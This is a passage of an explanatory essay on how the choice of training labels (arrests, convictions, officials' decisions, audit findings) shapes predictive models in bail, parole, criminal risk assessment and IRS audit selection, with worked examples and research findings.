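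That comparison assumes that people with the same arrest record have committed the same crimes. To relax this assumption, Zilka and colleagues estimated how many offences did not lead to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey in which people report their own conduct and any arrests. For violent, sexual and property crimes, they used a survey of victims, who describe the offender and say whether an arrest followed.

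The calculation starts from the number of arrests *A* in a demographic group for a type of crime, and the share of such crimes that lead to an arrest, *AR*. The total number of crimes is then *N = A/AR*. Some were committed by people with no arrest record, who don't appear in the data, so the researchers multiply *N* by *λ*, the share they attribute to people with a record. The number of hidden crimes to add is:

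*U = λN − A*

For example, suppose two groups each have 100 drug arrests, but 2 percent of drug offences lead to an arrest in the first group and 4 percent in the second. The first group has committed 5,000 offences and the second 2,500. If *λ* is 1, the researchers add 4,900 hidden offences to the first group's records and 2,400 to the second's.

The researchers can't know who committed the hidden crimes, so they assign them at random. Everyone in the group has some chance of being assigned each crime, and people with more arrests for that type of crime have a higher chance. The researchers then compare people with similar numbers of crimes, including the simulated ones. The table shows how much higher black people's scores were, on average, than those of matched white people, as a percentage of each tool's range.

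| Tool and what it predicts | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps grow because the tools count arrests, and people with the same arrest record can have committed different numbers of crimes, as in the earlier example of the heavily policed neighbourhood. When a test matches a black person with a white person by arrests, the white person has probably committed more crimes. The test therefore understates the gap between black and white people who have done the same things.

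The gaps between black and white people stayed fairly stable when Zilka and colleagues varied *λ* and the weight given to past arrests in the lottery. Estimating *λ* from data, instead of fixing it, made the gaps slightly smaller. The results for Hispanic people changed much more with these choices, and the researchers consider the data on this group too limited for reliable estimates.

The arrest rates are less certain. They come from national surveys, which may not reflect Harris County, and people may hide drug use from interviewers. If one group hides it more than another, the survey will undercount that group's offences and overstate its arrest rate. This matters because the result depends on differences in arrest rates between groups. When the researchers multiplied the arrest rates for black people by five as a test, the gap for the new-arrest score doubled from 7.1 to 14.2.

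A higher score for the same past conduct also doesn't prove that a tool overestimates someone's future offending. The study simulates earlier crimes but doesn't observe later ones, and two people with the same past may pose different risks for reasons the matching doesn't cover. The gap for the violent-arrest score is also hard to compare with the lower arrest rates of black violent offenders in the police files from the 16 states, because the two studies measure different things. Zilka and colleagues matched people on drug and driving offences as well as violent ones, and they think drug and driving offences probably account for much of the gap in the new-arrest score.

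### Predicting from an unequal past

Mayson argues that better crime data would solve only part of the problem, because every prediction assumes that whatever was associated with crime in the past will be associated with it in future. If the predicted event happened more often to black people in the data, an accurate model will predict it more often for black people.

Such a difference may be a distortion, as with marijuana, where police arrested one group more often for the same conduct. The remedy is then to choose a better target to predict or, if no reliable data exist, to make no prediction. Mayson rejects the common fallback of predicting any arrest, which is used because arrests are easy to measure. The difference may also be real, because poverty and segregation have exposed some groups to more of the conditions that lead to crime. Correcting the labels will not remove a real difference.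 Mayson takes no position on which explanation fits the violent arrests in Broward County and similar data.

Adjusting the scores to hide a real difference would make the tool miss more of the crimes committed by black people, and because most crime takes place within racial groups, most of the additional victims would be black. Going back to judges' intuition doesn't avoid the problem, since judges also predict from the past, only less openly. Mayson proposes changing what officials do with a prediction. A high score now tends to lead to detention, but it could lead to help with housing or treatment.

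Accuracy and equality are therefore separate goals when choosing training labels. Training on a perfect record of offending would remove the errors described above but could still give one group higher scores. Whether that would be unjust depends on what happens to people with high scores, which the choice of labels doesn't determine.

A risk assessment tool that was accurate when it was built can later overestimate everyone's risk of arrest. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (2023) followed children born in different years. Tools trained on the older cohorts systematically overestimated how likely the younger ones were to be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, whatever the type of model or set of predictors. Arrest records can't show how much of the difference between cohorts came from young people's behaviour and how much from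 policing.

### False convictions among death sentences

Convictions require more proof than arrests, so a smaller share of them should be false, but that share is hard to estimate. Antonin Scalia, a US Supreme Court justice, once cited an error rate of 0.027 percent. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death*, call this figure silly. It is the number of known exonerations, almost all in murder and rape cases, divided by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. About 95 percent of felony convictions follow a guilty plea, and hardly anyone looks at those cases again.

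Death sentences make up less than a tenth of 1 percent of American prison sentences but about 12 percent of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. Lawyers and courts keep re-examining these cases because a mistake could kill an innocent person. Gross and colleagues reasoned that if this scrutiny finds most of the innocent, exonerations can be used to estimate roughly how many people sentenced to death are innocent.

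Of the 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, 117 (1.6 percent) were exonerated through proceedings that began by the end of 2004. This underestimates the rate of false convictions, partly because exonerations take about ten years on average and many of the prisoners had arrived on death row recently. Another 36 percent had left death row for an ordinary prison sentence. Once they no longer faced execution, they were exonerated at about an eighth of the rate for prisoners on death row.

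Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when patients leave a study at different times. For each point after conviction, it compares the number of people exonerated, *d*, with the number still under threat of execution, *n*. Multiplying the chances of not being exonerated at each point gives the chance of reaching time *t* without exoneration:

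*S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … up to time t*

*n* excludes people once they leave death row, so their cases no longer count as ones that were scrutinized and not overturned. The estimated share exonerated after 21.4 years under threat of execution, 1 − *S*, was 4.1 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 2.8 to 5.2 percent).

The method assumes that people who left death row would have had the same chance of exoneration as those who stayed, which is probably wrong in two ways. Officials take more care before an execution, so the people they executed were probably less likely to be innocent. Officials also tend to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, so the people moved to ordinary prison were probably more likely to be innocent. This resentenced group was almost three times as large as the executed group. Even if none of the executed would ever have been exonerated,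 the estimate would hold as long as the resentenced prisoners had at least 1.77 times the average chance of exoneration.

An exoneration is also an official decision, and it can be wrong. If a tenth of the exonerated were guilty, the estimate would fall from 4.1 to 3.7 percent. Gross and colleagues expect the opposite error to be more common, because some innocent prisoners never find the evidence that would free them, so they regard 4.1 percent as conservative.

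This number is the share of convictions that are false, which differs from the false positive rate, the share of innocent defendants whom courts convict. Suppose courts convict 700 of 1,000 defendants and 4 percent of those convictions, or 28, are false. If 100 of the 1,000 defendants were innocent, the false positive rate is 28 percent. If 300 were innocent, it is about 9 percent. We can't tell from the exonerations which rate is closer to the truth, and they contain no information about guilty people whom juries acquitted.

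### Estimates for ordinary cases

Gross and colleagues warn against applying their figure to other crimes. Police and prosecutors are more likely to pursue a case with weak evidence when someone has been killed, which could make false convictions more common in murder cases. But a burglary defendant who pleads guilty after a short meeting with a lawyer has far less protection from mistakes, and no data show which effect is larger. The figure may not even apply to everyone convicted of a capital crime. Jurors with lingering doubts tend to choose life imprisonment, so innocence is probably more common among those who were not sentenced to death.

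One alternative is to ask prisoners. In a survey of nearly 3,000 people entering Pennsylvania's state prisons, 6 percent said they had been wrongfully convicted, according to Penn Arts & Sciences' *Wrongful Convictions Reported for 6 Percent of Crimes*. The researcher Charles Loeffler calls this an upper bound, because guilty prisoners have more reason to claim innocence than innocent ones have to claim guilt. The survey leaves out the many minor convictions that end in a fine or probation.

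Other estimates of the wrongful conviction rate vary. *Wrongful Convictions*, a paper from the US National Institute of Justice, says research commonly puts the rate below 5 percent of all convictions. Cassell, in *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate*, argues that the true rate for violent crime is lower than the usual estimate of 1 to 4 percent. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, give about 1 to 5 percent for capital cases and about 11 percent in some studies of cases with DNA evidence. They attribute the spread to differences in methods and types of case. They also caution that the 3,797 American exonerations since 1989 in the national registry don't measure how common false convictions are.

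Appeals correct few wrongful convictions. Toglia and colleagues describe a review of the first 200 people in the United States exonerated by DNA. Appeal courts had granted any form of relief to only 28 of them, and often upheld the other convictions, citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt or errors too minor to matter. A developer who limited training data to convictions that had survived an appeal would still have included most of these false ones.

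Known false convictions tend to share certain features, such as false confessions, mistaken eyewitnesses and official misconduct. A model could largely average out the errors if a few percent of convictions were false at random, but these shared features make that harder. Most people who confess are presumably guilty, so a model trained on convictions will learn to treat a confession as strong evidence of guilt. It will then make its most confident errors about innocent people who confessed under pressure.

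## Bail and parole: models of decisions tested against later outcomes

A model trained only on an official's decisions can still decide better than the official. This is the best argument for training on verdicts, and it is older than machine learning. Bail and parole are good places to test it because researchers can compare both the model's and the official's decisions with what people did after release.

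### The expert and the model of the expert

In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied clinicians who had used patients' scores on a personality test to judge whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgments, with a fixed weight for each test score, and checked both the clinicians and the formulas against the patients' diagnoses. Most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found much the same in a study of graduate admissions and called the method "bootstrapping". *Machines Finding Injustice* (Laqueur and Copus, 2020) traces the idea to early twentieth-century work on the quality of corn crops and notes that researchers have since applied it to loan defaults and sports draft picks.

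The formulas win because experts are inconsistent. A clinician may read the same scores differently on a Friday afternoon than on a Monday morning, while a formula always gives the same answer. Suppose an expert's judgment *J* is the sum of a consistent part *M*, which a formula can capture, and a leftover part that has nothing to do with *M* or with the outcome *Y*. Then:

*corr(J, Y) = corr(M, Y) × sd(M)/sd(J)*

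If the leftover part makes up 36 percent of the variance in the expert's judgments, the last fraction is 0.8. A formula whose answers correlate at 0.50 with the outcome would then be imitating an expert whose own judgments correlate with it at only 0.40.

The leftover part may also contain knowledge, such as what a judge noticed about a defendant in court. With the same numbers, the expert would beat the formula if the leftover part's correlation with the outcome were above about 0.17. So the case for imitating experts rests on the empirical claim that their departures from their own usual practice are mostly noise. Even where that is true, the formula repeats the expert's consistent mistakes.

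### Sending unusual decisions to review

Laqueur and Copus want to apply bootstrapping to a whole court or parole board. They would train a model on all its past decisions and use the predictions to choose which new decisions a human should review. They think a formula with a few fixed weights is too crude for legal decisions, so they recommend machine learning with any recorded feature that helps prediction. They would leave out features that should have no bearing on the merits: which judge heard the case, the time of day, the results of the preceding cases, or whether the judge's football team had won the night before. A model without these features averages over their effects. They compare the result to a world in which every judge votes on every case many times, in different moods, and the court adds up the votes.

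If litigants with one kind of case win 90 percent of the time, one who loses probably had an unusually harsh judge, or an ordinary judge on a bad day, and the court should review the decision. If litigants win half the time, neither a win nor a loss is suspicious.

Laqueur and Copus define the "degree of error" as the gap between the actual decision (1 for a grant, 0 for a denial) and the model's predicted probability of a grant. In one of their examples, an asylum claim has a predicted 0.95 chance of success. Granting it gives a degree of error of 0.05, while denying it gives 0.95 and puts the case near the top of the list for review. A court could also charge higher filing fees for appeals with a low degree of error. Where appeal judges must defer to the first judge, it might prioritize only decisions above 0.8 instead of those above 0.5.

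Using a decision model to flag cases for review is much more modest than letting it decide them. A human reviewer makes the final decision, so a mistaken flag mainly wastes time. Better screening could also help even if the reviewers were no wiser than the judges they reviewed. Laqueur and Copus point out that if only wrong decisions reached the appeal court, its judges could correct half of them by flipping coins.

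They list further advantages of predicting decisions rather than crime. Every case has a decision, so the selective labels problem disappears. Court files record decisions accurately but crime badly. The method also works where no later event could show who was right, as when a judge decides whether a workplace was hostile or someone qualifies for disability benefits.

However, all three advantages come from changing what counts as an error. Laqueur and Copus say they treat a decision as wrong if most judges would think it wrong, and they accept that someone might argue that all the judges are mistaken. The files are an excellent record of what judges think, but they are evidence of what a claimant was entitled to only if the judges are usually right.

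The score also depends on what the database leaves out. Laqueur and Copus interpret it as the share of judges who would disagree with the decision, but those hypothetical judges have only the information given to the model. If a parole board denies release because of a credible threat that arrived that morning and was never entered in the database, the denial will look like an outlier. A reviewer who reads the whole file can identify such cases, which is a good reason to use the model only for screening.

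### When most of the judges are wrong

Laqueur and Copus use the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, to justify following the majority. If each judge has a 70 percent chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of three judges is right 78 percent of the time, and a majority of a hundred or so is almost always right. But if each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35 percent of the time, and adding more judges lowers that percentage further.

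In a hypothetical example, a court randomly assigns 1,000 valid claims of one type to its judges. The claimants might have an illness that some judges don't believe is real. In one version, 30 percent of judges wrongly deny these claims, and in the other, 60 percent do.

| | 30% of judges wrongly deny | 60% of judges wrongly deny |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims the judges deny | 300 | 600 |
| Valid claims a model denies if it follows the majority | 0 | 1,000 |
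| Degree of error for a denial | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Degree of error for a grant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Decisions at the top of the review list | The 300 wrong denials | The 400 correct grants |

In the first version, the model corrects every mistake. In the second, it denies every claim, including the 400 that sympathetic judges would have granted. Using the model only for screening doesn't fully solve this, because it would direct reviewers to the correct decisions first, and reviewers who share the majority's view will reverse those decisions.

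The records from the second version would look the same as those from a court where the claims are invalid and 40 percent of judges are too generous, just as the two cities' fraud files looked the same. A decision model can therefore improve on a court for one type of claim while doing harm with another.

### Parole hearings in California

California's parole board makes both kinds of error. In *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings*, Laqueur and Venancio studied over 8,000 hearing transcripts from 2011 to 2014. At the time of their study, more than 35,000 people in the state's prisons were serving life sentences with the possibility of parole. The board must decide whether a prisoner would pose an unreasonable risk of danger to society, and it may consider any relevant and reliable information. Hearings typically last two to three hours, and the commissioners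 deliberate in private.

*Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, applies the voting idea to an original set of California hearings. It presents this as a demonstration of the potential of "synthetically crowdsourced" decisions, predictions that combine the judgments of many commissioners. Another chapter estimates how much federal appeals judges disagree with one another.

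Hong used machine learning to analyse 35,105 California parole hearings held between 2007 and 2019, and found that commissioners vary widely in how punitive they are and that the choice of commissioner significantly affects the result. Prisoners have no control over which commissioner they are assigned, and the assignment is unrelated to the danger they pose to the public. A model that averaged over commissioners would make decisions depend less on this chance assignment.

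Averaging decisions across commissioners would leave other patterns in place. In a set of more than 700 hearings, *Racial Disparities in Lifer Parole Outcomes* (2021) found that Black candidates were less likely to receive parole than white candidates. Hong also found racial disparities in the quality of candidates' lawyers, and that the quality of representation predicted the result. A developer could leave out the commissioner's name and still train a model that favours people with good lawyers. If the board as a whole underrates candidates with poor lawyers, the average of its decisions will contain the same mistake.

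A simulation based on grants and denials can measure how much the model would reduce disagreement. Testing whether the people it recommends for release are less dangerous requires data on what happened after release, which is missing for everyone the board kept in prison.

### Lenient and strict judges

In the Pennsylvania bail experiment, researchers had to choose a label for jailed defendants because the outcomes of releasing them were missing. Differences between officials, which Laqueur and Copus treat as noise to remove, can help with this problem. When a court assigns cases at random, some defendants whom one judge would have jailed go before a more lenient judge who releases them, so researchers can observe what they do.

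Suppose two judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 cases, so their defendants are similar. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 135 miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 112 miss one. Researchers take the 900 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are all recorded, and have a model trained on other cases choose 100 of them to jail. If 45 of those 100 missed court, the model's choices would have left 800 people free, 90 of whom missed court, compared with 112 of the 800 the strict judge released.

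In the example, the strict judge also chose the extra people to detain better than chance would have. The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient judge did, which prevented about 23 missed appearances. Jailing 100 people chosen at random from those the lenient judge released would have prevented about 15.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out what researchers can and can't learn this way. They treat the judge as an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a defendant goes free but is otherwise unrelated to how that defendant would behave. Let *D* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, *Y* be 1 if the released defendant misses court, and *Z* identify the judge. Under certain assumptions, the true rate among all defendants with recorded features *X*, jailed ones included, is:

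*P(Y\* = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)*

For the two judges, this comes to (13.5 − 11.2)/(90 − 80), or 23 percent. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge did, 23 percent is the rate among the 100 people on whom the judges differ. Applying it to all 1,000 requires also assuming that, among people with the same file, how much a defendant's release depends on the judge is unrelated to that defendant's risk. This seems unlikely, since judges probably disagree most about people who are riskier than average but not obviously dangerous. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong.

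Without it, the data give only a range. The lenient judge jailed 100 people, and anywhere from none to all of them would have missed court if released, so the true rate for the whole caseload lies between 13.5 and 23.5 percent. A more lenient judge would narrow the range. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest possible limits for the general case and present a method for training models when only limits are known.

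Inconsistency within a single official can help too. A prejudiced manager who is also erratic will sometimes hire the kind of person they usually reject, and a model can then learn from how that person performed. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* analyses this mathematically and finds that the larger the bias, the less inconsistency a model needs to correct it. But eliminating a bias completely takes extreme conditions, so a model is more likely to only reduce it.

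### Bail decisions in New York City

Kleinberg and colleagues' *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), on bail in New York City, is the best-known study to use differences in leniency. They trained a model on released defendants to predict failure to appear in court, which they called "crime" in the main analysis. By comparing judges with different release rates, they could observe outcomes for many people whom stricter judges would have jailed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they repeated the calculations under different assumptions about how much the judges knew that wasn't in the files.

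At the judges' release rate, the model's choices would have reduced crime by up to 24.7 percent. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. The model could achieve similar gains while also reducing racial disparities in detention.

The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants. *Man and machine* reports that above a certain level of predicted risk, they released people at nearly the same rate however high the risk was. Strict judges drew their additional detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next riskiest people. Judges also relied too heavily on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor crimes and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as high-risk.

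Kleinberg and colleagues then applied Goldberg's comparison to bail decisions. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and used it to choose whom to release. Its choices led to less crime than the judges' own. On the whole, the factors that made judges depart from their usual practice in individual cases, such as a defendant's manner in court, misled them.

The decision model did worse than the model trained on outcomes. This is expected, because a model of the judges removes their inconsistency but learns their habit of overrating the current charge. The comparison also somewhat favours the outcome model, which was tested on the same kind of recorded event it had learned to predict. Still, among the studies discussed here, this is the most direct evidence that a model trained on officials' decisions can do better than the officials when tested against later events.

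In a later study summarised in *Man and machine*, Rambachan (2024) used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting an algorithm decide only where judges made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. The results of letting it make every decision were better or worse depending on how one weighed detention against misconduct.

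Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some judges have useful knowledge. They studied how 62 judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations, and a minority did better than the algorithm. Adding details from the case reports to a model of the judges' decisions improved its predictions for this group. These judges were significantly less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. With so few judges, the pattern is only suggestive, but it points to a problem with following the majority, because a model trained on every judge's decisions would blend the better judges' knowledge with the others' mistakes.

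The size of any gain also depends on the tool. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points-based tool, in cases where judges could choose only between release on a signature and two levels of cash bail. The tool's recommendations led to more errors than the judges' decisions and were harsher than necessary. The same project included the first randomised field trial of such a tool, with 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations. Kleinberg and colleagues' figures come from a simulation in which the model makes every decision, so a model that only advises judges may achieve much less.

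### Parole in New York State

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) tested the New York parole board's decisions against later arrests. In 2011 the state legislature had told the board to focus on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, but critics complained that the board still denied parole because of the original crime. Laqueur and Copus trained an outcome model on 4,168 Black, Hispanic and white men released between 2012 and 2015, using 91 features to predict any arrest within three years and any arrest for a violent felony.

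The predicted risks of people denied parole looked much like those of people granted it. Laqueur and Copus then ranked everyone by predicted risk and calculated how many people the board could have released in 2015 without raising arrest rates above their actual levels of about 33 percent for any arrest and 6 percent for a violent felony.

| | Actual, 2015 | If the predictions are right | If people denied parole are twice as risky as predicted |
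|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate, with arrest rates no higher | 20% | 80% | 49% |
| Any arrest, with the same release rate | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, with the same release rate | 6% | 2% | 3% |

The bottom two rows show what would have happened if the board had released as many people as before but chosen those with the lowest risk of violent arrest. The last column is the basis for the claim that the board could have more than doubled releases without raising the arrest rate. The board could also have eliminated racial disparities in release rates with almost no reduction in the number released.

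The arrest rate in the table is the share of released people who are arrested. If the board considers 1,000 people and releases 200, a 33 percent arrest rate means 66 arrests. If it releases 490 at the same rate, there will be about 162. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that the board could have released more than twice as many people with no additional crime, although some of those arrests would have happened later anyway, because most prisoners get out eventually.

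The estimate also depends on how accurate the model is for people the board kept in prison. Laqueur and Copus couldn't compare strict and lenient commissioners, because their data didn't identify who heard each case. Such a comparison wouldn't have reached very far in any case, since a commissioner who grants parole to 40 percent of applicants still provides no outcomes for the other 60 percent. They tried three other checks:

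- They trained a model of the board's own decisions and applied it to 3,642 people who were denied parole and had a second hearing by the end of 2015. It gave them an average chance of release of 20 percent at the first hearing, and the board released 24 percent at the second. If hidden facts had made their release almost impossible, the second figure should have been much lower.
- They followed 6,784 people who were denied parole but left prison when their sentences ended. The model predicted arrests in general accurately, but it predicted violent felony arrests for 9 percent of them, and the real figure was 11.7 percent.
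- In 2017 the board's release rate rose to 31 percent, apparently because of political pressure and new commissioners. The model predicted that 15 percent of those released would be arrested within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the whole error came from people the board would previously have kept in prison, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted.

The board therefore knew something that the files didn't show, but apparently not enough to justify its decisions on grounds of risk. Doubling the risk of everyone denied parole is a cautious allowance compared with errors of 30 and 50 percent, but it assumes that the model underestimates everyone's risk by the same proportion. If the hidden risk were concentrated among people whose files make them look safe, the ranking would be wrong and the board would have more reason for its caution. The second check is the most informative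 because it uses real outcomes for people the board rejected. It can't cover prisoners with a maximum sentence of life, who get out only if the board agrees.

### Other purposes and other outcomes

The New York study doesn't show whether the board was bad at judging risk or had another aim. About 1 percent of people released after a second-degree murder conviction were arrested for a violent felony, compared with almost 12 percent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. The board treated the burglars more favourably than their risk justified, which looks more like punishment, or fear of a scandal, than a failure to predict. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge that the law allows the board to consider more than risk, but argue that the comparison is still useful because nearly everyone thinks risk should matter.

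Economists call this the omitted payoff problem. It is smaller in the bail study because, according to *Man and machine*, the law required those judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the judges might have been sparing people with jobs or families, and the gains remained. But later arrests cannot show that a judge was wrong to jail someone to protect a particular witness, or that a board was wrong to keep a murderer in prison because 15 years seemed too little.

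The outcomes are also flawed, because the New York records cover only unsealed arrests within the state and arrest is an uneven measure of offending. Laqueur and Copus included violent felonies partly to limit this problem, but the category contains few cases, with only 21 arrests for murder among the 4,168 men in the training data. An outcome model may therefore beat the board at predicting arrests partly by learning whom the police tend to arrest.

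Failure to appear is a better measure in this respect because the court records it directly, whatever the police do. *Man and machine* recommends giving more weight to studies that use such outcomes, which counts in favour of the bail results. But failure to appear is still a crude measure of what the judge has to decide, because someone who mixed up the date counts the same as someone who left the country.

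Bail and parole decisions are also unusual because they depend on predicting what a person will do if released, so releasing the person can show whether the prediction was right. Waiting provides no such test when an employment tribunal decides whether a dismissal was unfair, or when a benefit office decides whether a claimant lied about her income last year.

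## Tax enforcement checked against random audits

A tax return describes a year that is already over, so an investigator can still find out whether it was correct. Every year the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits a random sample of taxpayers. These audits give researchers findings about people nobody suspected, which bail and parole files lack.

### Operational and research audits

Most IRS audits are operational audits, which examine returns the agency selected as suspicious. The IRS carried out about 780,000 of these for tax year 2014, out of about 148 million returns filed. The selection methods are confidential but include simple rules, manual checks and risk scores. In recent years, about 70 percent of audits took place by mail. The IRS typically asks the taxpayer to prove a few items, such as where a child lived, and does not examine the rest of the return.

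For research audits, the IRS divides taxpayers into groups and draws returns at random from each, and researchers weight the results to represent the whole population. Auditors check these returns almost line by line, which takes so much work that the agency does only about 15,000 research audits a year, roughly 2 percent of all audits.

Only research audits, which select returns at random, can show how much the IRS misses. Suppose 10,000 people claim the same deduction, and the agency audits the 100 most suspicious returns and finds errors in 80. It still doesn't know how many of the other 9,900 have errors. If auditors also check 500 of the 10,000 at random and find errors in 100, about 2,000 of the returns are probably wrong, so the operational audits caught about 4 percent of them. Research audits also find errors that an operational audit would miss on a return it examined, such as hidden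 business income when the audit letter covered only a child.

### Audit rates by race

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, combined the 2014 operational audits with 71,878 research audits from 2010 to 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each return's main filer was Black. They used the person's first name *F*, surname *S* and neighbourhood *G*, an area of 600 to 3,000 people:

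*P(Black | F, S, G) ∝ P(F | Black) × P(S | Black) × P(G | Black) × P(Black)*

The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers therefore checked the probabilities for about 2.5 million taxpayers against North Carolina voter records, in which people state their own race.

They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first counts each return partly towards the Black average and partly towards the non-Black average, according to the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. This understates the gap if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line relating that probability to the audit rate. This overstates the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods face more audits than others of the same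 race, perhaps because they have lower incomes. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The difference was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which is large given that the agency audits only about half a percent of returns. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

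Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports workers on low and middle incomes. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount left after cancelling the person's tax. In 2014 it was worth up to $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more. The IRS audited 1.45 percent of claimants and 0.31 percent of everyone else.

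Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, but this explains only about a fifth of the audit gap in the main analysis. Among claimants, the audit rate was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as high for Black taxpayers. Time reports that Black taxpayers made 21 percent of EITC claims and faced 43 percent of EITC audits. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because software selects most of these returns without using race.

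Black claimants did tend to underreport more tax than other claimants. To check whether this explained the gap, Elzayn and colleagues compared people who had underreported similar amounts:

*P(audit | group, amount) = P(amount | audit, group) × P(audit | group) / P(amount | group)*

The last term is the share of the whole group that underreported each amount. The group includes people the IRS never suspected, so this share has to come from research audits. The IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting, including zero.

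### Simulated selection rules

The researchers next treated the randomly audited EITC claimants as a small population whose errors were all known. They applied four selection rules to it, each choosing 1.45 percent of claimants for audit. Two rules, called "oracles", ranked returns by what the auditors had found. The other two ranked returns by the predictions of a machine learning model, which used largely the same information that the IRS has when it selects returns.

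| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, known | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Most underreported tax in total, known | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Most underreported tax in total, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Selecting returns for overclaimed credits leads to more audits of Black claimants, while selecting them for total underreported tax leads to fewer. The IRS keeps its formula secret, but public documents describe its main EITC selection system, the Dependent Database, as meant to find people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated rule with that aim also produces a racial gap close to the real one.

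### Why the target changes who is selected

Two hypothetical EITC claimants show how this happens. An aunt correctly reports earnings of $20,000 but claims two nephews who lived with her for only five months, although the rules require more than half the year. A builder with one child earned $100,000 but reports $20,000, so his income appears low enough for the credit.

1. An auditor finds that the aunt overclaimed $6,000 in credits and made no other mistake, so her total underreporting is $6,000.
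2. The builder overclaimed $3,000 in credits and also owes $19,000 in tax on his hidden income, for a total of $22,000.
3. A model trained to predict overclaimed credits ranks the aunt first.
4. A model trained to predict total underreported tax ranks the builder first.

Both rankings are accurate. They differ because credits have a maximum value, while the tax due on hidden income does not. The IRS audits so few claimants that only the top of the ranking affects who is audited, and the claimants at the top of a ranking by total tax are mostly those who hid large amounts of income.

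The research audits show the same pattern. Among the returns with the largest overclaimed credits, 80 percent wrongly claimed a child or other dependent and 27 percent underreported business income. Among the returns with the most underreported tax in total, 27 percent wrongly claimed a dependent and 86 percent underreported business income. Auditors rejected at least one dependent on about 27 percent of Black claimants' returns and 16 percent of non-Black claimants' returns. But non-Black claimants were about twice as likely as Black claimants to be among the top tenth of people underreporting business income.

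Elzayn and colleagues don't try to explain the difference in dependent errors, but they suggest that marriage rates contribute. Someone who helps support an unmarried partner's child generally can't claim that child, and Black Americans are less likely to be married.

Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. If the IRS changed the target but did the same number of audits, the share involving substantial business income would rise from 3 to 93 percent, and costs would rise almost tenfold. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but the agency might have to do fewer audits at first because it has a limited number of trained examiners.

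### A poor target and a badly measured one

Comparing the two oracles separates a poor choice of target from errors in measuring it. Both draw on the same auditors' findings about the same people, and neither has to predict anything. The difference between auditing 2.31 percent and 0.74 percent of Black claimants therefore comes entirely from which findings each oracle counts when selecting people to audit. This comparison resembles the Oracle Test that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, but uses real audit results.

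Overclaimed credits are a reasonable audit target for an agency trying to reduce improper credit payments, which make up about a quarter of EITC spending, but a poor one for an agency trying to recover as much unpaid tax as possible. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress doesn't require the IRS to prioritize credit errors over other kinds.

Changing the target would not correct a measurement error. If the aunt's nephews had lived with her for eight months but she couldn't prove it, the auditor might still reject her claim, and the label would then be wrong under either target. Switching to total underreported tax would move her down the ranking, but her file would still record an error she hadn't made.

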